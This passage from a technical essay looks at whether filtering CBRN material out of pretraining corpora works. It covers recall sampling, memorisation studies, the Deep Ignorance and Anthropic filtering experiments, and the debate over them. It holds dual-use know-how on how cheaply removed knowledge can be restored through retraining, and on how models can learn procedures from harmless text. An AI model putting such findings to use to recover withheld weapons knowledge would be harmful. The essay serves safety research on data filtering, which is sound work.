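If the true share were above this limit, fewer than 5% of samples would contain no relevant pages. If the sample contains one relevant page, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of pages sampled.

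This test would be practical for the biology list. Finding no proxy knowledge in 14,000 unflagged pages would put the share of unflagged pages containing it below about one in 4,700 and support a recall of 98%. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label about 75,000 flagged pages, so labeling 14,000 unflagged ones would have been a modest addition. An expert would have to check any page the model marked as relevant, because a few mistaken labels could otherwise greatly lower the estimated recall.

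The same test works badly for chemical weapons instructions, which are much rarer. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 unflagged documents from the English part of the Apertus index and finds nothing. The upper limit is 3 in 10,000. Across 5.3 billion documents, that leaves room for up to 1.6 million relevant ones. Larger samples lower the limit in proportion:

| Documents read, none relevant | Relevant documents that could remain | Reading time at a minute each |
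| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |
| 100,000 | 160,000 | 10 months |
| 1 million | 16,000 | 8 years |
| 100 million | 160 | 800 years |

The reading times assume one person working 40 hours a week.

These limits are little help in judging recall unless the auditor also knows how many relevant documents the search found. Suppose the matches include 3,000 pages of instructions. After a clean sample of 10,000, recall could still be as low as 0.2%. To show that recall is at least 75%, the standard the lawyers set, the auditor would have to show that the search missed no more than 1,000 pages, which would take a clean sample of about 16 million.

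People can't read 16 million pages, but a classifier could score them and pass the suspicious ones to a reviewer. If it recognises only half of the relevant documents, the upper limit doubles. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, someone has to read about 160,000 pages. The classifier may also miss the same documents as the term list, particularly if its training examples came from pages that the list had flagged. It could then find nothing in the sample even if those documents were there.

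### Looking where misses are likely

Blair and Maron had the same difficulty with a collection about 130,000 times smaller. For most of their requests, less than 2% of the documents were relevant, so they judged that a random sample of the whole collection would have to be too large to manage, and they sampled only the parts that seemed promising.

An auditor of a training corpus could sample separately from documents about practical chemistry. Suppose a classifier identifies 50 million such documents among the 5.3 billion in the corpus. If a random sample of 10,000 from that group contained no relevant documents, the group could contain at most 15,000, about a hundredth of the limit for the whole corpus. If a sample of a million contained none, the limit would be 150. Other groups worth sampling include scanned books, pages in languages that the term list does not cover, and pages close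 to known matches, such as other parts of a document that a website has split up.

This approach puts no limit on how many of the remaining 5.25 billion documents are relevant. The auditor would have to sample those separately, and a sample of 10,000 with no relevant documents would still allow for nearly 1.6 million. Targeted sampling is a good way to show that a search has failed, since each missed document it finds lowers the highest possible recall, but it cannot show that a search has succeeded. Blair and Maron used it to prove that the lawyers had found far less than 75% of the relevant documents, though it could not have confirmed a recall of 75%.

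Each missed page may also contain a name or phrase that the auditor can add to the list. The auditor then has to test the longer list on a new sample, because testing it on the pages that supplied the new terms would repeat the mistake of counting pages that the list had already flagged.

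## What an occurrence count says about learning

An auditor who finds every relevant page still doesn't know what the model learned. A model may learn to recite a textbook paragraph about aspirin, recall a fact such as its melting point, or explain why a student's batch came out impure. Repetition in the training data helps a model recite text and recall facts, so counts are somewhat useful for predicting both. They are much less useful for predicting whether a model can explain or carry out a procedure, because it may learn the necessary skills from pages that never mention the product.

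### Counts or prevalence

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues reported counts for their chemical terms instead of prevalence. They write that, according to earlier research, memorisation and knowledge acquisition are "determined by information occurrence rather than prevalence". They cite *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a study of OpenAI's early model GPT-2. The study shows that occurrence matters, but does not compare it with prevalence.

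One experiment used a page from GPT-2's training data that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. The researchers gave the model the opening that all the links shared, generated 10,000 continuations, and checked which links it reproduced exactly. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. The 345-million-parameter version reproduced about half of the frequent links, and the smallest, with 117 million, reproduced none.

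All the links were in the same training corpus, so a link with twice the count also had twice the prevalence. The experiment therefore cannot show which of the two matters.

It also exposes a weakness in document counts, which are probably what the Apertus auditors published. Each link appeared in only one document, so an Elasticsearch hit total would be 1 for both the link that occurred 359 times and the link that occurred eight times, although the largest model had memorised only the more frequent one.

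To separate the effect of count from that of prevalence, researchers have to put the same text into corpora of different sizes. Wei, Godbole and colleagues did this in *Hubble* (2025) with book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times, then inserted the whole set into one corpus of 100 billion tokens and another of 500 billion. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each corpus.

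The models trained on the larger corpus memorised the inserted text less well, even though they had seen it just as often. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in very small test models. The auditors' premise therefore looks wrong for memorised text, and Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data with more training text. Their largest corpus is about a thirtieth the size of those used for leading commercial models, so the effect may differ at that scale. Other researchers found in 2025 that a near-constant number of documents planted in the training data can affect models of different sizes, which suggests that the absolute count matters more for some kinds of learning.

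Auditors can avoid the problem by publishing the size of the corpus along with each count.

### Reciting a passage

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how often models can reproduce their training data. Under their strict definition, a piece of text *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if *s* directly follows some passage of *k* tokens in the training data, and the model, given that passage and always picking the most likely next token, outputs exactly *s*.

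They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile. A random sample of the corpus would have contained very few repeated passages, so they selected passages by length and number of copies, about 500,000 in all. They gave each model everything except the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it could supply the rest. Three things made a large difference:

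- **Copies.** Over a range from 2 to 900 copies, each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that the models could complete.
- **Model size.** A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

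Some passages, such as lists of consecutive numbers, are easy to guess. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Both rates are far higher than for typical training text because the sample contained so many repeated passages.

The relationship between copies and memorisation was much less consistent in other models. Among passages that occurred 100 times, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters memorised 53.6%, while a 3-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family memorised 3.5%. T5 learns by filling in gaps instead of continuing a text, so the two tests are not quite the same. T5 models also memorised a larger share of passages with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196. Many passages in the lower range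 were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

Meta's OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlapped with The Pile. Even the version with 66 billion parameters memorised less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or small differences in the corpora's contents caused this. For the Apertus models, even 128 copies of a passage made no measurable difference on average.

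We therefore can't convert a count into a probability of recitation without knowing a lot about the model. Models are generally unlikely to recite text that occurs only once, at least if they are as small as the ones in this study. Carlini and colleagues expected much larger models to memorise many passages with only a handful of copies.

Recitation is also less dangerous when it requires a long prompt, because someone who must supply 450 tokens of a manual to get the next 50 probably has the manual already. But a short prompt can sometimes produce a lot of text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* reports that GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", and 799 digits when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". A tester who tries only one prompt may therefore greatly underestimate how much a model has memorised.

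### Recalling a fact

Most people who want information from a model don't need the original wording. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studied how often a fact has to occur in the training data before a model can answer a question about it.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" compares models' answers to trivia questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. To find such documents, a program first identified the people, places and things named in each one, which took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents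 and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

On a second set of questions, people who could read the relevant background text did best on the facts with the fewest relevant documents, so rare facts were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the relevant documents, and its accuracy fell. The documents were therefore at least partly responsible for the correct answers.

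Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that contained both the subject of a question and its answer, whereas an auditor who searches for a chemical's name looks for only one of the two. They also tried counting every document that named the subject, or every document that named the answer. Both counts were correlated with accuracy overall, but neither predicted accuracy on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. By the same logic, millions of pages about aspirin would not help a model learn the drug's melting point if hardly any of them gave it.

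Counting pairs also produces false matches. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes a stricter method that counts a fact only when both names are in the same sentence. This should exclude many accidental pairs, but it will also miss explanations that give the subject in one sentence and the answer in the next.

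An outsider may be able to estimate these counts without access to a company's training data. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora, including C4, The Pile and Wikipedia, and ranked the trivia questions by how many relevant documents each corpus contained. The rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A search of a public corpus could therefore give a rough idea of which subjects appear most often in a closed model's training data. It would be less reliable for weapons, because only some developers filter out that material.

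### Newer evidence on facts

Later work confirms that frequency matters in larger and more recent models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and correct. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

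quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of academic works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ are estimated from the data. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and a simpler version based on model size explains 74–94% within single model families.

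On the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families, while a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. Making a model ten times larger therefore helped about as much as choosing a topic with 500 to 1,000 times as many publications. A count that is too low to matter for one model may still matter for a larger one.

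Smith and colleagues did not search any training data, so *S* is only a stand-in for how often a topic appeared in it. The references were also ones the models generated, probably skewed towards famous works, so a question about one particular obscure paper would be a harder test.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about some 14,700 facts, using different names for the same subject, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". The models often answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under another. Changes in spelling or punctuation had little effect, while abbreviations and alternative names had more. In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly in 23.7% of the question pairs.

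The researchers also counted how often each name appeared in the training data of three model families. The combined count for all of a subject's names usually helped predict accuracy, even after they controlled for the count of the name used in the question. A model can therefore apply some of what it reads about "acetylsalicylic acid" to a question about "aspirin". An auditor should count all of a compound's names together, and a tester should ask about it using more than one name.

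Neither count predicted accuracy well. The partial correlations, which measure the link between one count and accuracy after allowing for the other, were at most 0.15 for all the names together. Kandpal and colleagues' smooth curves hide this variation because each point is an average over at least 500 questions. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned 8% of facts that occurred only 1 to 10 times during a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. Counts are therefore better for predicting how many trivia questions a model will get right than for predicting whether it knows a particular fact. An auditor worried about a few weapons procedures needs to know whether the model has learned those particular procedures.

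A correct answer may also come from a shortcut instead of knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) notes that larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in the training data of the OLMo 2 models, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore do well by picking the name that appeared more often in its training data.

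### Why equal counts can teach different amounts

Suppose "aspirin" occurs 1,000 times in each of four small corpora. The last column below lists expected results based on the studies above, not measurements.

| Where the 1,000 occurrences are | Documents | Documents after removing copies | What the model would probably learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One short explanation, copied to 1,000 sites | 1,000 | 1 | The exact wording, if the copies stay in |
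| 1,000 explanations in different words | 1,000 | 1,000 | The facts that the explanations share |
| 1,000 different shop listings | 1,000 | 1,000 | Typical prices and pack sizes |
| One catalogue with 1,000 entries | 1 | 1 | The layout of the catalogue |

Copies mainly help a model recite. Different explanations of the same thing share few long runs of identical words, so they do little for recitation, but each one counts as another relevant document in Kandpal and colleagues' sense. In real corpora, a new document on a subject often contains new information. Smith and colleagues assume that additional papers on a topic usually introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones, so ten times as many papers on a subject do not give a model ten times as much practice on each fact. Wei and colleagues have released models trained on paraphrases of their inserted text, which other researchers could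 use to compare copies with restatements directly.

Deduplication reduces the number of copies the model sees, but sometimes by less than developers intend. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with and without deduplication. For passages that originally had fewer than 35 copies, removing exact duplicates cut the share the model memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, it did not help. The researchers think some near-copies got through, which is likely for text that many sites have reposted with small changes. An auditor should therefore search the deduplicated corpus and still expect to find repeated text.

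The order of the training data also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six models with the inserted text at different stages and found that a model can forget text that doesn't appear again later in training. They recommend putting sensitive data early in training. Two documents with the same count may therefore have different effects if one appears only in the first tenth of training and the other only in the last. This makes the gap in the Apertus search more serious, because most of the text that the auditors did not index came in the later stages.

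The text around a name also affects what a model learns. *LMEnt* found that a model with 1 billion parameters was more accurate about facts when the training text named both subjects explicitly. A page that uses "aspirin" once and then "the drug" may teach less than one that repeats the name. A source's reliability may matter too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that fitted the rest of their training data than from sources that contradicted it. If this also happens in pretraining, a careful textbook could teach a model more than a forum full of mistakes, even if both mention a compound equally often.

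### Procedures learned from harmless text

The studies of recitation and recall assume that the relevant text names the thing in question. A harder objection to counting is that a model may be able to put together an answer from ordinary chemistry without having read any hazardous instructions.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues investigated where models get the ability to follow a procedure. They put 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They then estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced each answer.

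The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Doing that millions of times would take too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation called an influence function. It estimates how much more or less likely the answer would become if the document had slightly more weight in training. Ranking the whole training corpus this way for a single question would still take about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens.

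The two kinds of question drew on the training data in different ways:

| | Factual questions | Mathematics questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the answer in the 500 most influential documents? | For 55% of questions (smaller model) and 30% (larger model) | Almost never |
| Do the same documents influence different questions? | Mostly not | Often, if the questions need the same method |
| How much does a single document matter? | More | Usually less |

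For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often explained how to calculate a slope, in words or in code, but used different numbers. The answers did not appear in these documents, even when they appeared elsewhere in the sample. The models seem to have learned a method from many examples and applied it to new numbers, so searching for the answer would not have found the documents they learned from.

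If chemistry works in the same way, a model could learn how to plan a reaction, purify a product or diagnose a failed experiment from thousands of pages about dyes, medicines and school practicals, none of which would match a list of weapons terms. An auditor could remove every page that names a particular compound, and the model could still learn these skills.

One rule is enough to calculate the slope between any two points, but a chemist also needs facts about particular substances, many of which can't be derived from general rules. Ruis and colleagues found that factual answers depend more on specific documents, so searching for those documents is still worthwhile. They also tested only mathematical tasks that the models could already do reliably. Methods carried over between questions of the same type, but not from one type to another. The results make it plausible that a model could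 assemble part of a chemical procedure from harmless text, but they don't show that it could assemble a whole one.

Models can also sometimes infer facts that their training data never states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports experiments that fine-tuned models on data that contained only indirect evidence of a fact. For example, the data might give the distances from an unnamed city to several known ones. Across five tasks, the models could state the missing fact directly and use it in new situations, without writing out any reasoning first. In some cases they did this even though they failed when the same examples were in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

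This finding weakens the argument that a model can't learn something that no document states. But the experiments used fine-tuning on a small set of closely related examples, which makes the hidden pattern much easier to find than in pretraining, where the clues might be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. The hidden information was also simple, whereas a working procedure has many steps, and an error in any of them could make it useless.

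Nobody knows how far either kind of inference goes in practice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list it among the unsolved problems for open models. They ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in realistic settings from harmless data that a filter has approved and, if so, how much data it takes, how good the data has to be, and how the answers change as models grow. They are also unsure whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. They expect the most useful evidence to come from realistic changes to the training data of frontier models, which few researchers outside the large companies can make.

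### What a count can bound

A count does set an upper limit on how much a model has read about something under a given name:

copies of a passage containing the name ≤ occurrences of the name

documents that explain the compound by name ≤ documents that contain the name

If an obscure name occurs in 12 documents, at most 12 documents in the training data explain the compound under that name. This makes the model less likely to recite or recall an explanation, but doesn't rule it out. BLOOM answered about a quarter of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents. The limit applies only to the names and text that the auditor searched. If developers train on a document several times, the auditor also has to count it once for each time.

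The upper limit is useful only when the count is low. The count sets no lower limit, because a name can occur in a million shop listings without a single explanation.

The number of times a weapon's name appears in the training data puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on the skills a model learns from ordinary chemistry. An auditor could count general chemistry pages instead, but every large web corpus contains many of them, so the total would do little to distinguish a model that can help make a weapon from one that can't.

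## What happens when the flagged text is removed

Term counts, precision and recall describe a corpus. To measure how the flagged text affects a model, researchers have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes that text, then give both the same test. If the model trained without it scores lower on the dangerous subject, the other model learned something from the flagged text. If the scores match, the filter may have missed other pages with the same content, or the model may have learned it from pages that no filter would flag, such as those on ordinary chemistry. The test may also be too crude to show a difference.

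The filtered and unfiltered models have to train on the same amount of text. Otherwise, the filtered one might do worse simply because it trained on less. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so it held as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on a few documents twice.

These experiments are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, and those models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

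The comparison also measures the effect of removing the filter's false alarms. Most of the pages that the biology term list flagged were probably harmless, so part of any drop in scores may come from losing ordinary biology. A third model, trained after removing a similar amount of only harmless biology, would separate this effect from that of removing hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues do not list one among the models they released. They did release a model trained with the stricter classifier threshold, which removed far less text, but they left it out of their table comparing the filtered models.

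### Removing dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more academic papers and question-answering examples. They compared an unfiltered model with models trained on two filtered versions of this text:

- **Strong filter:** removes every document that the term list flags.
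- **Weak filter:** does the same for the web text, but in the later stage removes a flagged document only if the classifier also objects to it.

They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which have four options each. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, and three language models that saw only the options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers therefore separated out the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly:

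| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Random guessing would score 25%. On the 868 harder questions, filtering lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. With that many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the drop is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The difference between the two filters is small enough that it could be.

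Filtering also lowered scores on the guessable questions by 17 to 24 points. Guessing well probably takes some knowledge of the subject, since someone who knows a little virology can rule out an implausible option without reading the question.

The published totals imply that the three language models also guessed 27%, 29% and 34% of the other 868 questions correctly from the options alone. Those models were more capable than the ones under test, and so probably better at guessing, but a filtered model could still score 34% or 35% largely by guessing.

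A different test format supports this. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer when the prompt left out the other three. On the 1,076 questions that work in this format, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, while the strong-filter model (24.4%) and the weak-filter model (26.8%) scored at about chance.

The filtered models might have done badly because their training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on almost 99,000 more documents of such questions, screened with the term list. Both models improved by about two points on the harder biology questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

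Average scores on general tests changed little. Across four tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, compared with 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Most of the apparent gain from the weak filter came from a seven-point rise on a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Removing virology text is unlikely to help with that, so the rise is probably a side effect of the change in the training mix or ordinary variation between training runs. If scores can move that much for unrelated reasons, a small loss from filtering could also go undetected in these tests.

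It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge afterward. The researchers further trained them on 305 million tokens from papers closely related to the dangerous subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the suppression but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

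O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Material about real weapons might be even harder to assemble. They did not test how good the data would have to be.

In one experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the last stage of training. They expected this to reduce the filtered models' knowledge of biology further, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a multiple-choice score can rise without a model learning anything true, which is a reason for caution about differences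 of a few points.

### Why a three-point drop is called a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic with text about all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Their filter lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, although the drop is 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score.

The larger figure comes from measuring both scores from 25%, the score for random guessing:

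- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Share remaining: 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67, a reduction of 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable because random guessing would still score about 25%. If a model can answer some of the questions and guesses the rest at random, a score of 33.7% means it can answer about 12% of them, and 30.8% means about 8%. By this estimate, the filter removed about a third of the model's small amount of knowledge.

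A percentage of such a small number is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

The same calculation makes it easier to compare the two experiments:

| Experiment | Unfiltered | Filtered | Drop in points | Reduction above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
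| Chen and colleagues, CBRN | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 | 47% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | 43.2% | 33.9% | 9.3 | 51% |

The biology filter was only about one and a half times as effective by the relative measure, though the difference in raw points makes it look about three times as effective. Even the relative comparison is rough, because the models and filters differed, and because O'Brien and colleagues left out the most guessable questions, while Chen and colleagues do not mention doing so.

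Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or computer code at the threshold they chose. Results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds but hurt at others. They did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge, but they recommend that others do.

Neither experiment isolates text about chemical weapons. O'Brien and colleagues filtered and tested only biology, and Chen and colleagues published a single score for all the weapon types, which can hide large differences between them. If half the questions were about chemistry and half about biology, a drop of 5.8 points in biology and none in chemistry would produce the same 2.9-point average drop. So the 33% figure does not show how much knowledge of chemical weapons the filter removed.

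### Larger models lose more

Both experiments used models much smaller than the ones that worry governments most, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports on a series of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the subject to remove. The version of filtering that worked best replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it.

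Researchers estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. To match the largest filtered model, it would need about one seven-thousandth of that model's computation if the filtering removed individual tokens, and about one thirtieth if it removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering had smaller effects on smaller models.

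The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. The computation needed to train models this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest model would have used about 1/900 as much as the largest. A model trained with 1/7,000 as much would be smaller than any in the series.

Filtering also had a large effect on other tests. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered a health question by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correct written answers in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

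The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers deliberately added slightly more labeling errors, filtering became much less effective. The added errors included both missed text and harmless text flagged by mistake, so the result does not show how much damage comes from missed text alone. But it suggests to developers that a filter with slightly more errors may remove much less knowledge.

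*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models that read protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Databases label each sequence by its source organism, so the researchers did not have to use a list of terms to guess which sequences to remove.

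Maiwald and colleagues scored predictions by how closely the ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. From the smallest model size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical. They also cite a July 2026 study by Ethan Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

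The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size in these results, but this does not mean that larger filtered models are less capable than smaller ones. The filtered protein models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, only more slowly, and a large filtered model could be more capable than a small unfiltered one. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know its actual ability, which the relative measures do not measure directly.

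The trend could also reverse. The paper on token filtering warns that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, and it calls for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Narrow filters and cheap recovery

Maiwald and colleagues also compared narrow and broad filters. For their 650-million-parameter models, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest (4.8% versus 0.11%), but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to the models' predictions of viral sequences. The damage was mostly limited to the virus families that the researchers had removed, which suggests that the models had learned about each family mainly from its own sequences.

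That is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove a small amount of dangerous material without losing much else. But a protein family has distinctive sequences, while a procedure for making a chemical weapon shares most of its methods with ordinary chemistry. A narrow chemical filter may therefore leave more of the relevant information in the training data.

Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the protein models' lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. Training a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also restored some of the lost performance on viral mutations. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would cost about $50 if suitable training data were already available.

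The cost estimates leave out the work of finding the data. This matters little for viral proteins, since most sequences are in public databases, but it could matter a lot for weapons instructions, as O'Brien and colleagues argued. If so, filtering may work mainly by forcing an attacker to find the missing material, and it would offer little protection against someone who already had it.

The two studies of model size disagree about whether larger models are harder to restore. The share of the original training data needed for recovery grew with model size in the protein models but shrank in the medical experiments. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance. The two studies also used very different kinds of data.

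### Unsafe pictures from safe training data

A filtered model may produce unwanted output even if nobody retrains it. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* by training versions of one text-to-image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence, nudity or self-harm. Each version made 10,000 pictures, and 9,000 of the prompts were attempts to get something unsafe.

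| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe pictures produced |
| --- | --- |
| None, by the strictest filter | 13.6% |
| None, by the ordinary filter | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing the unsafe images reduced the unsafe output, but most of it remained. The strictest filter discarded any image flagged by at least one of four classifiers, which removed 14.7% of the collection. Most of the classifiers not used for filtering flagged only about 1% of the remaining images, too few to explain the unsafe output that persisted. With harmless prompts, every version of the model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time.

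Part of the problem was the text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers for the picture generator. When the researchers replaced it with one designed to be safer, the unsafe share fell to 9.6%. They think the rest comes from the generator's ability to combine ordinary things into new scenes. For example, a model trained on pictures of knives, people and red paint may be able to produce a picture of a stabbing without having been trained on one.

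In their experiment, the prevalence of unsafe images mattered more than the count, which bears on which figure auditors should report. Two of the collections held the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among about 8 million images and the other among 1 million. The model trained on the smaller collection produced a higher share of unsafe pictures, 26.2% compared with 20.6%. It also trained on each image more often, because both models trained for the same number of steps. To test whether this repetition explained the difference, the researchers doubled the training time for another model without changing the share of unsafe images, and its unsafe output stayed almost the same.

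The effect also depended on what the images showed. Weapons and drugs was the largest category, with 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, but it accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that all the unsafe images added to the unsafe output. Ranking the categories by count would therefore have misidentified the one that contributed most.

Filtering pictures is a poor guide to filtering chemistry, because a model can assemble a violent scene from familiar objects, while a working procedure depends on exact facts. In earlier experiments with text, language models trained without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction here. They think filtering does little to prevent general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, because these do not depend on precise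 knowledge. They expect it to work better for scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents.

This would explain why filtering worked in their experiments and failed in others, but they present it as a hypothesis. Chemical weapons would not fit neatly into either case, because the facts about a particular agent may be in only a few documents, while the laboratory skills are in a great many.

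### The dispute over chemical and biological filtering

Anthropic has published the most directly relevant experiment on filtering CBRN text but appears to have lost enthusiasm for the method. In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons.

He agreed that the idea is appealing. If a model knew nothing about a dangerous subject, nobody could get help with it by jailbreaking the model or stealing its parameters. But he gave several reasons why this had not worked out:

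- Removing only very specific information about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do.
- Removing more had mixed results. Further research might have improved them, but would probably have meant taking out a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists.
- Models increasingly use tools to look things up, so what they remember from training matters less. Anthropic also tried filtering the material that models could look up, but did not think this gave enough protection.

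Anthropic prefers classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. According to Wei, these protect well against misuse, and the company can update them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. He did not rule out filtering training data on subjects with few legitimate uses.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for the biology study, replied that other researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds. He asked how much dangerous knowledge the filters had removed compared with useful knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple term list or a more careful method. He also asked whether its tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks written by experts, and whether the company had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

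He asked what had replaced the removed documents. In his team's work, he said, adding extra general biology text made up for most of the harm to ordinary biological knowledge. If Anthropic had not tried this, it might have overestimated how much useful scientific knowledge a model has to lose through filtering.

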